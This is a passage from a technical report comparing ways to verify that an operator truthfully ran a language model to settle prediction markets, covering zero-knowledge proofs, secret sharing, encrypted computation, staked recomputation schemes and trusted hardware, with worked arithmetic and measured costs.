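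Even this can fail at scale. A 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than Sable's prime p. If a false pair appeared exactly p times, its terms would add up to zero modulo p and the check would miss it. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than p.

Tables can also become too large. Liang and colleagues address this by splitting the input of the exponential function into digits. For example, exp(−3.47) equals exp(−3) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.07), so three tables of ten rows each can replace a single table of 1,000 rows.

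### Removing the conversation

In all these checks, the client supplies random numbers at the right moments. This doesn't suit a blockchain, where thousands of computers check the same record at different times. A trader who only reads the exchange afterwards also can't rule out that the client and operator agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the client's choices with a hash. The operator hashes the claim, the commitment and all messages so far, and uses the result as the next random number. In the matrix example, the operator would hash A, B and C to get the vector. Changing the 50 to 51 would change the hash and therefore the vector, so the operator can't design an error around a vector it already knows. The whole exchange becomes a single file, and anyone can recompute the hashes.

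But the operator can now test false matrices in private until one passes, which would take about a hundred attempts with a modulus of 101. The soundness error therefore has to be so small that no feasible number of attempts would help. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, about 1 in 10³¹, including the effect of a small computing puzzle that makes each attempt require more computation. In zkLLMPoT, the chance of passing by luck is below 2⁻²⁰⁹, so the cryptography of the commitments is the weaker point, at about 2⁻¹²⁷. These figures are negligible next to the model's own mistakes, but they assume the hash is a perfect source of randomness, an idealisation that researchers have found ways to attack.

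### From small networks to whole replies

SafetyNets (2017) was, by its inventors' account, the first system to prove that a deep neural network's output was correct. Ghodsi and colleagues combined sumcheck for matrix products with a similar protocol for the steps between layers. The system had no lookup tables, so the network could only square its numbers between layers, and the client calculated the last non-linear step itself. This was enough for networks of three or four layers that recognised handwritten digits or speech sounds. Both sides knew the weights, so SafetyNets offered correctness but not secrecy.

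Language models need softmax in every layer, where the client can't step in. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, solved this problem for models of up to 13 billion weights while keeping the weights secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) credits this to two ideas, a lookup method for non-linear functions and a dedicated protocol for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. A year after *zkLLM*, Qu, Sun and colleagues arranged the equations for non-linear functions more efficiently in *zkGPT* and applied it to GPT-2. Solberg objects that both systems approximate those functions without fixing the exact whole-number model that the operator serves.

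*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. Each proof includes one hash tied to the data entering the layer and another tied to the data leaving it. The outgoing hash of layer 5 must equal the incoming hash of layer 6, so an operator can't swap the data between them. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time. An auditor could save time by checking only the most sensitive layers, but Wang says the full guarantee requires all of them. NanoZK reduces rounding errors by using lookup tables with 65,536 rows, compared with 256 in zkLLM. However, its evidence comes from small models. Wang measured proofs of complete transformer blocks, the repeating units of a language model, up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2's width of 768.

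FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), works with a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, and hides its roughly 400 billion weights. The team stated the protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge there. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions, and that the team doesn't promise they match. A mismatch would matter more in the code that checks proofs than in the code that makes them, because a faulty checker could accept a false verdict.

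FlashProve and Sable, both from November 2026, differ in how much of a reply they prove. According to Solberg, whose system is the rival, a FlashProve proof by default covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. One token can be enough for a market's verdict, which can be just "Yes" or "No". But if the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning is part of the given text, so an operator could write a biased argument itself and truthfully prove that the model would follow it with "Yes". An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but a reply that the operator has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

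Sable's proofs cover every token in the reply and the rule for stopping. If the model samples its tokens at random, the proofs also cover the sampling, which uses a random number that the operator didn't choose. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights, so Sable suits open models. With FlashProve, the operator has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. For public questions and an open model, Sable's guarantee is closer than FlashProve's to what the 200 markets need.

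Both systems require the operator to serve a special whole-number model. Song (2026) tries to remove this requirement in *FlashProve-Next* and prove replies from ordinary floating-point models without changing how a company runs them. The checks produced no false rejections when Song calibrated them on five models. The argument that the fastest version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

### Proofs about training

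A proof of inference does not show where the weights came from. In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proved that a model resulted from running a declared learning method on committed data, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system, Kaizen, extended this to deep networks by proving every training step, including the calculations that adjust the weights. Each step adds to the computation required, so proving the training of a large language model is not yet feasible.

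Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT lets a developer prove a different claim, that the finished model gets a certain score on texts that an auditor chose. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule, and the developer publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor then reveals the test texts, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the score without showing the weights. Because the developer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, it can't tune the model to the test. The same procedure can measure how well the model predicts text, compare its performance on two groups or look for signs that it memorised a particular document.

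This is useful for the shared AI because traders care more about how well the judge judges than about how someone trained it. Kota's Kalshi questions would make a poor test, because a developer could have trained on them. An auditor could instead collect recently settled questions and reveal them after the commitment. Each set works only once, since the developer sees the questions during the test.

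The proof doesn't cover how the model was trained, so a developer could have used stolen or poisoned data and still pass. PAL\*M's hardware attestation does cover the training, but it requires trusting the chip. A good score also doesn't show how the model behaves on questions outside the test, including any that trigger a backdoor. And zkLLMPoT is still a prototype. Liang and colleagues measured its operations one at a time on made-up numbers and added up the results.

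### Splitting a secret among several operators

MPC removes the operator who sees everything. Its usual building block is secret sharing. Suppose that one of the model's weights is 7. Working modulo 101, the owner splits it into three shares, 45, 80 and 84, and gives each to a different operator. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each operator multiplies its own share:

| | Share of the weight | Share × 3 | Modulo 101 |
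|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 45 | 135 | 34 |
| Operator 2 | 80 | 240 | 38 |
| Operator 3 | 84 | 252 | 50 |
| Sum | 209, or 7 modulo 101 | | 122, or 21 modulo 101 |

The results add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, although no operator saw the 7. The operators can add two secret numbers just as easily, because each operator adds its own shares.

If the input is secret too, the operators have to multiply two shared numbers, and the result includes terms such as operator 1's share of the weight times operator 2's share of the input. Neither can calculate that alone. A standard solution uses two random numbers, u and v, and their product w, all of which the operators hold only as shares. Let u = 60 and v = 20, so that w is 1,200, or 89 modulo 101. The operators reveal the weight minus u, which is 48 modulo 101, and the input minus v, which is 84. These look random to anyone who doesn't know u and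 v. The product then follows from

w + 48v + 84u + 48 × 84 = 89 + 960 + 5,040 + 4,032 = 10,121

which is again 21 modulo 101. Each operator can work out its share of this sum. But the operators have to exchange messages for every layer of such multiplications, and the non-linear steps need still more, which is a large part of why MPC is slow.

Operators 1 and 2 learn nothing about the weight by comparing 45 and 80, because every possible weight from 0 to 100 fits some third share. If operator 3 joins them, they recover the 7 immediately. The number of colluding parties that a system can tolerate depends on the protocol, as Allen and colleagues note. This example tolerates two out of three, but losing any one share stops the service. Shamir's secret sharing can require fewer shares to recover the weights, which would let the service survive a failure but would also let fewer operators steal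 them.

Collusion is hard to detect, because operators can combine their shares in private and keep running the protocol as normal. MPC is therefore awkward to use in a network that anyone can join, where one person could register as all three operators and the cryptography would offer no protection. It makes most sense where the parties have opposing interests or reputations to lose, such as a bank, a university and a rival AI company.

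### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs only one operator. A toy scheme, far too small to be secure, shows how it can work. The client has a secret key, 10,007, and wants to send the input 3. It hides the 3 by adding some noise, which is a random multiple of 100, and a random multiple of the key:

3 + 2 × 100 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,238

The operator multiplies this by the weight, 7, without learning that it encrypts a 3, and returns 351,666. The client divides the result by its key, keeps the remainder, 1,421, and reads the answer to 7 × 3 from the last two digits, 21.

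The noise has grown from 200 to 1,400 in the process. After enough multiplications it would exceed the key, and the client would decrypt nonsense. Real schemes limit the number of operations or periodically refresh the encrypted data, which takes a lot of computation. Early systems also could not compute most non-linear functions. Ghodsi and colleagues note that CryptoNets, which ran neural networks on encrypted inputs, was limited to squares and sums, as SafetyNets was.

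The operator in this example still knows the weight. If the owner encrypts the weights as well, someone has to hold the key that decrypts the results. A smart contract can't keep the key secret. A key committee could decrypt the results, but its members could also collude to decrypt the weights.

### Why secrecy doesn't prove correctness

Encryption doesn't stop the operator from multiplying by 8. The client would then decrypt 24 and see nothing unusual. Basic MPC has the same weakness. If operator 3 reports 51 instead of 50, the shares add up to 22. An operator who can't read a market's question could still damage the verdict, or run a cheaper model on the encrypted data.

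More elaborate MPC protocols include checks that let honest participants detect cheating. But Allen and colleagues point out that MPC doesn't leave a proof for outsiders to verify later. The traders in the 200 markets are outsiders, so they can't tell if the operators all agree to falsify a verdict.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that methods for private inference can also verify inference with little overhead. Secrecy plausibly helps because an operator who can't read the questions can't tell a real one from a test whose answer the client already knows, which makes it difficult to cheat only on the real ones. These hidden tests catch an operator who cheats often, but they may miss one who falsifies a single $50,000 verdict.

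A stronger combination is a collaborative proof, which Allen and colleagues describe as a bridge between the two methods. Several operators hold shares of the weights and the question, and together they produce one zero-knowledge proof without assembling the secrets in one place. Traders can check this proof like any other. If all the operators collude, they can still steal the weights and read the question, but they can't produce a valid proof of a verdict that the committed model didn't give.

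## Checking answers by recomputation and financial penalties

Anyone who has the model, the question and the evidence can check a verdict by running the model again, without a cryptographic proof or a special chip. But having several operators repeat every computation multiplies the computing required, so optimistic verification repeats a computation only when someone disputes the result.

### Narrowing a dispute to one instruction

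Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, borrowed the idea from blockchain systems that already process payments this way. For one of the 200 markets, their design would work as follows:

1. The market requests a verdict.
2. An operator who has deposited a stake runs the model and posts the answer on the blockchain.
3. Watchers, who have also deposited money, rerun the model.
4. A watcher who gets a different answer opens a dispute, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step.
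5. The smart contract carries out that step itself and takes the loser's deposit. If nobody objects before the challenge window closes, the answer is final.

The fourth step keeps the contract's work small. A program moves a computer's memory through a series of states, and the two sides agree on the first state but not on the last. The watcher publishes a hash of the state halfway through. If the operator agrees with it, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a trillion instructions take about 40 rounds. The contract then executes the one instruction still in dispute, using only a small piece of the memory.

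Translating a whole language model into such instructions would be very slow, because the contract's simulated processor can't use a GPU. The processor also has at most 4 GB of memory, while the LLaMA model that Conway and colleagues used took up 26 GB. They therefore split the dispute into two phases. The parties first use ordinary hardware to find the disputed operation in the neural network, and then translate only that operation into instructions.

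One honest watcher is enough to defeat a false answer. If each of ten watchers has a 50% chance of being malicious, the probability that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. This calculation assumes the watchers are independent. If one company runs all ten, the probability falls to 50%.

### Why honest machines disagree

This kind of dispute only makes sense if honest machines always get the same result. GPUs often don't, because they can add the same numbers in different orders, and the order affects floating-point rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

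A GPU divides a long sum into parts, works on them in parallel and combines the results. How it divides the sum can depend on the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from GPU code in which the batch size determines the number of parts. The same market question could therefore get "Yes" from a quiet server and "No" from a busy one, if a tiny difference in the result changes one token.

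Engineers often blamed differences between repeated runs on parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He argued that changing server load was the main cause. A typical run of a language model usually includes no additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first, according to a passage from the post quoted in Willison (2025).

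Deterministic kernels solve part of this problem. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a deterministic kernel divides and combines a sum in the same way for every batch size. This slows the GPU somewhat. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that the rule is stricter than necessary, because each token of a request only has to go through the same order of additions every time that request runs. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must also give the kernels the same inputs.

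Conway and colleagues avoided the GPU's rounding by using whole numbers and doing floating-point arithmetic in software. Later designs use the GPU's own arithmetic but control the order of its operations.

### EigenAI, from receipt to lost stake

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) combines deterministic kernels with optimistic verification. Its intended uses include prediction-market judges. It builds on EigenLayer, where people who have deposited ether to secure Ethereum pledge the same deposit to back other services.

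1. The client signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of GPU and the random seed. It can include a hash of the evidence.
2. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer.
3. It encrypts the request and the answer and publishes them with the receipt on EigenDA, a storage network, so that the evidence is available if a dispute arises.
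4. During the challenge window, anyone can request a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request. This carries no penalty. Anyone can also file a full challenge.
5. A full challenge summons a committee of verifiers, chosen at random in proportion to their stake. Each starts a TEE with approved code, and a key committee releases the decryption key to it after checking its attestation.
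6. The TEEs rerun the request and compare their answers with the operator's, byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the committee report a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses its stake, and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, every output was identical. Outputs from an H100 and an older A100 never matched exactly, so operators and verifiers must use the same type of GPU. That restriction may ease, because *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that set the order of additions using only the shape of the calculation, so the order is the same on every device. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during EigenAI's testing, and operators must now use error-correcting memory. Without it, an honest operator could lose its stake because of a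 memory fault.

EigenAI's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Identical hardware and software produce identical bytes.
- EigenDA keeps the published data available throughout the window.
- At least two thirds of the verifiers' stake is in honest hands.
- The verifiers' TEEs are intact.
- Too few members of the key committee collude to reconstruct the key.

Alves and colleagues say that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but a committee must vote to punish it. Dishonest verifiers need two thirds of the committee to approve a false answer, but just over one third to take an honest operator's stake. If honest verifiers held exactly two thirds of all stake, a randomly drawn committee would be less than two thirds honest about half the time, so the system needs a larger honest share than the stated minimum.

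A broken TEE would do most harm to secrecy. Every verifier's TEE reconstructs the same private key, which decrypts all the requests published since the last key change, so an attacker who extracts it from one machine could read every confidential invoice in that part of the log. An operator working outside a TEE sees all the data unencrypted without breaking anything, because operators run the model and do the encrypting themselves. The design makes TEEs optional for operators, but a table in *EigenAI* lists operators as never seeing unencrypted data.

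Web searches are another gap, because a search repeated next week may return different pages. Alves and colleagues leave signed records of such searches to future work. Until then, a market would have to collect its evidence first and put a hash of it in the request.

### Two providers and a weak referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, mainly from the company Gensyn, in which the client gives the same job to at least two providers instead of waiting for a volunteer to object. If the answers match, the client accepts them immediately. If they differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

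The referee first finds the step of training or inference at which the two runs diverge. In a long training run, the providers save hashes of the model at intervals, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. The providers then repeat only the interval just before that mismatch, saving hashes more often. With 20 saved states at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

The providers next send a hash for each operation in the disputed step, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. What happens then depends on the difference:

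- If the providers list different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the agreed model.
- If they claim different inputs, earlier hashes that both providers accepted show which input is genuine.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, so that honest providers' results would match on different GPUs. Each cell in a matrix product is a sum of products. RepOps calculates the cells in parallel, in any order, but adds up the products within each cell in a fixed order. The 2025 version worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, which is too little for the largest models. The team also hadn't built a smart contract that could act as referee, since Ethereum has no native floating-point arithmetic.

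Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one provider is honest. But if two providers collude and return the same false verdict, no dispute begins. The choice of providers therefore matters as much as the protocol for a $50,000 market.

### Accepting small differences

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) allow for rounding differences instead of removing them. They ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences at each operation and tripled them to get a tolerance. In a dispute, the parties look for the first operation whose output falls outside its tolerance. If the discrepancy is large, a mathematical limit on rounding error can settle the dispute. Otherwise a small committee votes, using the tighter measured tolerance.

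A cheating operator could alter results within the tolerance, so the team tested whether small changes to numbers inside the model could make it choose a different token or label. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B against the looser mathematical limits. An operator could still exploit a near tie between "Yes" and "No". Two GPUs running the model correctly might choose different words and both be within tolerance, so the operator could try several GPUs and publish the verdict it prefers.

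*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a numerical fingerprint of the model's internal state. Once every 32 tokens the model writes, the operator takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer. Rounding affects large values less, so they are easier to reproduce. The operator encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up only 258 bytes. A checker runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token, and compares the resulting values with the operator's.

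The comparison checks each floating-point number's exponent, which gives its rough size, separately from its mantissa, which gives its digits. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart. Honest runs on different hardware and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Altered prompts produced at least 67, even when the alteration was a short instruction to praise tacos, and a different model produced at least 125.

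However, the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Ong and colleagues admit that an operator could write the reply with a cheap model, run the expensive one over it and pass the check. A dishonest operator could also write "Yes" itself and pass in the same way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted machines, used TOPLOC together with separate checks on how the machines chose their tokens. A market would need such checks too. TOPLOC also has difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning or minor changes to a prompt, and either might change a close verdict.

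### How large the stake must be

All these methods can expose a false verdict, but an operator may still gamble that nobody will look. Suppose it gains g if the false verdict stands, and someone catches it with probability p. If caught, it gains nothing and loses its stake S. Its expected profit is

(1 − p)g − pS

which is negative only if

S > g(1 − p)/p

At p = 5%, the stake must be more than 19 times the possible gain:

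| Chance of catching the operator | Stake for one $50,000 market | Stake for all 200 markets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.95 million | $990 million |
| 5% | $950,000 | $190 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $40 million |
| 50% | $50,000 | $10 million |
| 90% | about $5,600 | about $1.1 million |

The last column assumes that all 200 false verdicts are caught or missed together, for example because a single random draw decides whether anyone audits the whole batch. Separate audits greatly reduce the stake needed. If each verdict has its own 5% chance of an audit, an operator who falsifies all 200 will almost certainly fail at least one audit. If the operator still keeps its gains from the other markets, a stake of about $9.5 million would be enough. If one failed audit reopens every verdict before anyone gets paid, the $950,000 stake that protects a single market also protects all 200.

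Alves and colleagues use the same expression for expected profit and conclude that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability". This is too optimistic, because when the stake equals the possible gain, cheating loses money only if the chance of catching the operator exceeds 50%. They also cite the millions of ether behind EigenLayer, but a false answer costs the operator only its own stake. The total pool matters more for the cost of corrupting the verifiers, which also depends on how concentrated the stake is.

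A penalty large enough to deter an operator from cutting computing costs can be far too small to deter one who would profit from manipulating the answer. Yao and colleagues base part of their minimum penalty on the computing cost that an operator saves by running a smaller model. If the saving is one cent and p is 5%, that part comes to just over 20 cents. They argue that more targeted manipulation would cost more than the fee for the job, but someone with a $50,000 bet on the answer has more to gain than the fee.

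Large stakes are also expensive for honest operators. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $190 million costs $9.5 million a year, almost as much as all the money in the 200 markets. Wrongful penalties add to that cost. If one in every 10,000 checks wrongly took an honest operator's $950,000 stake, the operator would lose an average of $95 per check.

### Waiting for someone to look

A longer challenge window can raise p. If each day brings an independent 5% chance that someone checks a given verdict, the chance over seven days is about 30%. The stake for one market then falls from $950,000 to about $116,000. But the winners wait a week for their money, whereas UMA's undisputed answers become final within two days. *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on a competing approach, calls the typical seven-day wait the main limitation of opML and considers it unsuitable for most applications. A betting market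 can probably tolerate such a delay better than a trading bot can.

No window helps if the watchers don't check. They need the model and suitable hardware, and they earn nothing from confirming that an honest answer is right. Conway and colleagues analyse this "verifier's dilemma" as a game. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat and L the watcher's own loss if a false answer stands. Checking pays only if the operator cheats more often than

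C/(R + L)

If a check costs $1 and R + L is $100, this threshold is 1%. An operator who falsifies one verdict in 200 stays below it, so a watcher who cares only about money does better by not checking. A reward of $475,000, half of a $950,000 stake, would lower the threshold to about one in 475,000. But a watcher can count on that reward only if no one else reports the cheating first, and if the stake deters all cheating, nobody earns it. The reward also has to be less than the full stake, or a cheating operator could report itself under another name and get all its money back.

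Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge" to make watchers check answers. The operator first publishes only a hash of its answer combined with its own address. Each watcher then hashes the answer combined with their own address. If the result is below a set threshold, the watcher must respond in time or pay a penalty. A watcher who hasn't run the model shouldn't know whether they have to respond. Checking is worthwhile when the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to respond is greater than the cost of a check. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and the chance of having to respond is one in 1,000, a penalty just above $1 would be enough.

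This scheme would fail if the model answered only "Yes" or "No". A lazy watcher could hash both answers, find that neither hash requires a response about 99.8% of the time, and run the model only in the remaining cases. To prevent this, the hashed answer would have to include something hard to guess, such as the model's full reasoning or its numerical scores for each token.

Paid random audits depend less on volunteers. Yao and colleagues would fund them from user fees and treat voluntary challenges as an extra. In *INTELLECT-2*'s training network, the machines had no information about which of their outputs the validators would check. Random selection sets a minimum for p as long as operators can't predict or influence the draw.

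Experience so far provides little evidence of whether watchers are doing their job. *Fortytwo* reports that an AI oracle run by ORA, which used opML, handled millions of inferences without a successful attack. But a false answer that nobody checked might never appear in such a record.

### Combining TEEs with challenges

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes using trusted hardware to shorten the wait. The operator runs the model inside a TEE, which signs the answer together with a hash of the question. An application can accept the answer provisionally after about half a second. Watchers can still challenge it during a longer window, and the operator must produce zero-knowledge proofs for some randomly chosen answers. An attacker who steals a TEE's signing key could forge a provisional answer, but that answer would still be subject to the challenges and random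 checks. The team, from the company DGrid AI, tested the design in simulations.

The random checks provide much less protection than the proposed rate of 1% suggests. In the published algorithm, the 1% chance applies to a whole batch of answers, and the contract then picks one answer from that batch to be proved. If the 200 markets form a batch, a single false verdict has a 1-in-20,000 chance of being picked. Without watchers, the stake for that one $50,000 market would have to be almost $1 billion. Chan and colleagues instead rely on at least one active, honest watcher to make detection nearly certain.

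Watchers can check an answer by rerunning the model when the question is public. If the question contains a confidential invoice, they can't, because only the TEE can decrypt it and the design doesn't specify how watchers would get the decrypted text. EigenAI handles this by rerunning private requests inside the committee's TEEs, which again requires trusting the hardware.

Chan and colleagues suggest generating proofs more often when more money is at risk, from never for a one-cent query to every time for a $1,000 trade. By that standard, the verdict in each of the 200 markets would need a proof, and the hybrid would no longer avoid the computation that proving requires.

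A market could use the TEE's answer as an early notice and hold the money until the challenge window closes. If it pays out immediately, the operator can still lose its stake to a successful challenge, but the market may not recover the winnings. The operator then keeps g even when caught, so the stake must exceed g/p. At a 5% chance of detection, the stake must exceed $1 million for one market and $200 million for all 200.

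## Measured speed and cost of each method

Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can slow it by less than 2%. Proving an answer cryptographically takes tens of times as much computation as producing it. Recomputation falls in between, because the extra computation depends on how many answers someone checks.

### Trusted hardware

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each test twice on a server with eight B200 GPUs, once with NVIDIA's confidential mode and Intel TDX on and once with both off. The disks, GPUs and model files stayed the same. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048, turning on both protections reduced throughput by about 3%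 on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight.

The GPU itself calculates as fast as before. The delays come from communication, because the mode encrypts two channels:

- Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sends around 185 commands for every step of a reply, which adds 2.3 milliseconds per step. Its output on a 9-billion-weight model fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.
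- Traffic between GPUs loses 10 to 18% of its bandwidth. This matters when several GPUs work on the same model.

Small models on unmodified software slow down the most. Qwen3-8B on one GPU lost 34 to 39% of its throughput because the standard software left the GPU idle while sending each token back to the CPU. With patched software, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost a median of 1.2% and at most 6.5%. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13% longer in the better configurations and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers.

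Short replies also increase the loss when several GPUs share a model. On MiniMax-M2.7, the loss rose to 14% when replies shrank to 256 tokens. A market judge may face this problem because it may read a long file of evidence and write a short ruling. In a separate test with 256-token replies, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000 tokens of input to 14.5% with 32,000. But the loss on Qwen3.5-397B, which the team divided among the GPUs in a way that needs less traffic, fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. An operator can therefore avoid much of the loss by dividing the model well.

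Overhead was much higher in older tests. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a GPU from the same Hopper generation as the H100, with prompts and replies of 128 tokens, and measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. Much of the improvement since then probably came from software rather than the newer Blackwell hardware, because a Blackwell B200 running unpatched software did about as badly as the H200 with large batches.

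Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. They assumed the hardware's protection works, didn't time attestation or start-up, and tested only one server. A model spread over several servers would probably lose more speed, since the confidential mode blocks the usual fast route between a GPU and the network.

### Deterministic inference and reruns

Making honest machines produce identical results slows them only slightly. Alves and colleagues tested EigenAI on H100 GPUs with a batch of eight and sequences of 1,024 tokens, using NVIDIA's standard matrix library as the baseline. Deterministic matrix multiplication was 2.4% slower, or 4.1% slower with mixed number formats. Inference as a whole was 1.8% slower. Alves and colleagues don't name the model they used, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a large model on several GPUs.

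Rerunning answers adds more overhead than making them deterministic. If one verifier repeats 5% of all answers, total computation rises by about 7%. Sending every question to two providers, as Verde does, doubles it. About 1.5% of UMA's proposals draw objections. If the same share of answers were disputed and sent to a ten-member committee, the committee's reruns would add 15%.

### Proofs of a whole answer

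In 2024, Buterin estimated that proving an AI computation had an overhead of about 200 times. Systems for proving language-model computations were slower at the time. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At two operations per weight and token, the pass needs about 53 trillion operations. The GPU in that test can do this in under a second, so the real overhead was probably above 1,000 times.

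Those results are now history, as Solberg's comparison shows:

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | One A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | About 200 KB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16-core CPU | Not stated | 21.8 s | 101 KB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB |
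| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 346 MiB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | One H100 | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt |

The zkLLM and zkGPT proof sizes come from Gong and colleagues and from Wang. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores. FlashProve falls in the same range as Sable if we count only the 16 billion weights that Maverick uses for each token. Both new systems also need one-off setup, with FlashProve taking 39 minutes to commit to the model and Sable taking about 24 minutes to compile its software on each new type of machine.

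The overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Sable's 92.5 seconds is 50 times what Solberg's own serving software takes for the same 4,096 tokens, but about 90 times what a standard 8-bit version of the model takes. For another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead is only 17 times, mainly because Solberg's software runs that model slowly. Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the time an eight-GPU server takes to read the prompt. A fair summary for late 2026 is an overhead of 40 to 95 times.

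Further gains may come from routine engineering. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that speeding up one step of a prover often moves the bottleneck to the next. In Sable, letting the GPU replay a recorded list of commands instead of waiting for the CPU at each layer cut the time for one proof from 133 to 106 seconds.

The start-up Attestable announced a similar speed in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. At that rate, 4,096 tokens would take 77 seconds. Attestable labels this an alpha result, and as of 12 August it had published nothing that outsiders could rerun.

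### Proving all 200 verdicts

At 15 minutes per proof, one prover would need 50 hours for the 200 markets. Sable would need just over five hours on one GPU, if each question, its evidence and the reply fit in 4,096 tokens. At the rental price Solberg uses, $2.50 an hour, each proof costs 6.4 cents and all 200 cost $12.80. Proving four verdicts at a time would take three and a half hours and cost $8.80. Three GPUs, each proving one verdict at a time, would finish within two hours, the shortest objection period UMA allows.

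FlashProve could do the job in nine batches, or about 33 minutes, but only for prompts of up to 1,024 tokens and verdicts of a single token. Long reasoning increases the time and cost, and at 16,384 tokens per verdict, Sable would need 22 hours and $56.

These sums are tiny compared with the $10 million in the markets and with the cost of a stake. A market with a seven-day challenge window needs a $116,000 stake, and locking that up for the week costs about $111 at 5% annual interest, more than 1,700 times the price of a Sable proof. For public questions and an open model of this size, the cost of computation is no longer a good reason to prefer stakes to proofs.

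The 200 Sable proofs would take up about 26 GiB, and one CPU core would need an hour to verify them. That is far too much for a smart contract, so traders would have to run the check themselves or rely on someone who had. The same number of proofs at zkLLM's size would total only 40 MB. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by making a smaller proof that the original passes verification. The part that handles hashes exists and would add about 6% to the proving time, but the rest is unfinished.

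### Proving a random sample

Gong and colleagues note that an operator can also answer immediately and prove the answer later if an auditor selects it. Proving a random 10 of the 200 verdicts with Sable would take 15 minutes and save about $12. But a single false verdict would go undetected 95% of the time, and each market would again need a stake of $950,000. The saving is too small to justify this at Sable's prices, but proving only a sample makes more sense for a model whose proofs are far more expensive.

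Another way to reduce proving time is to prove only random parts of the computation behind each answer. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the operator divides a run of the model into chunks and commits to the data that passes between them before learning which chunks to prove. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

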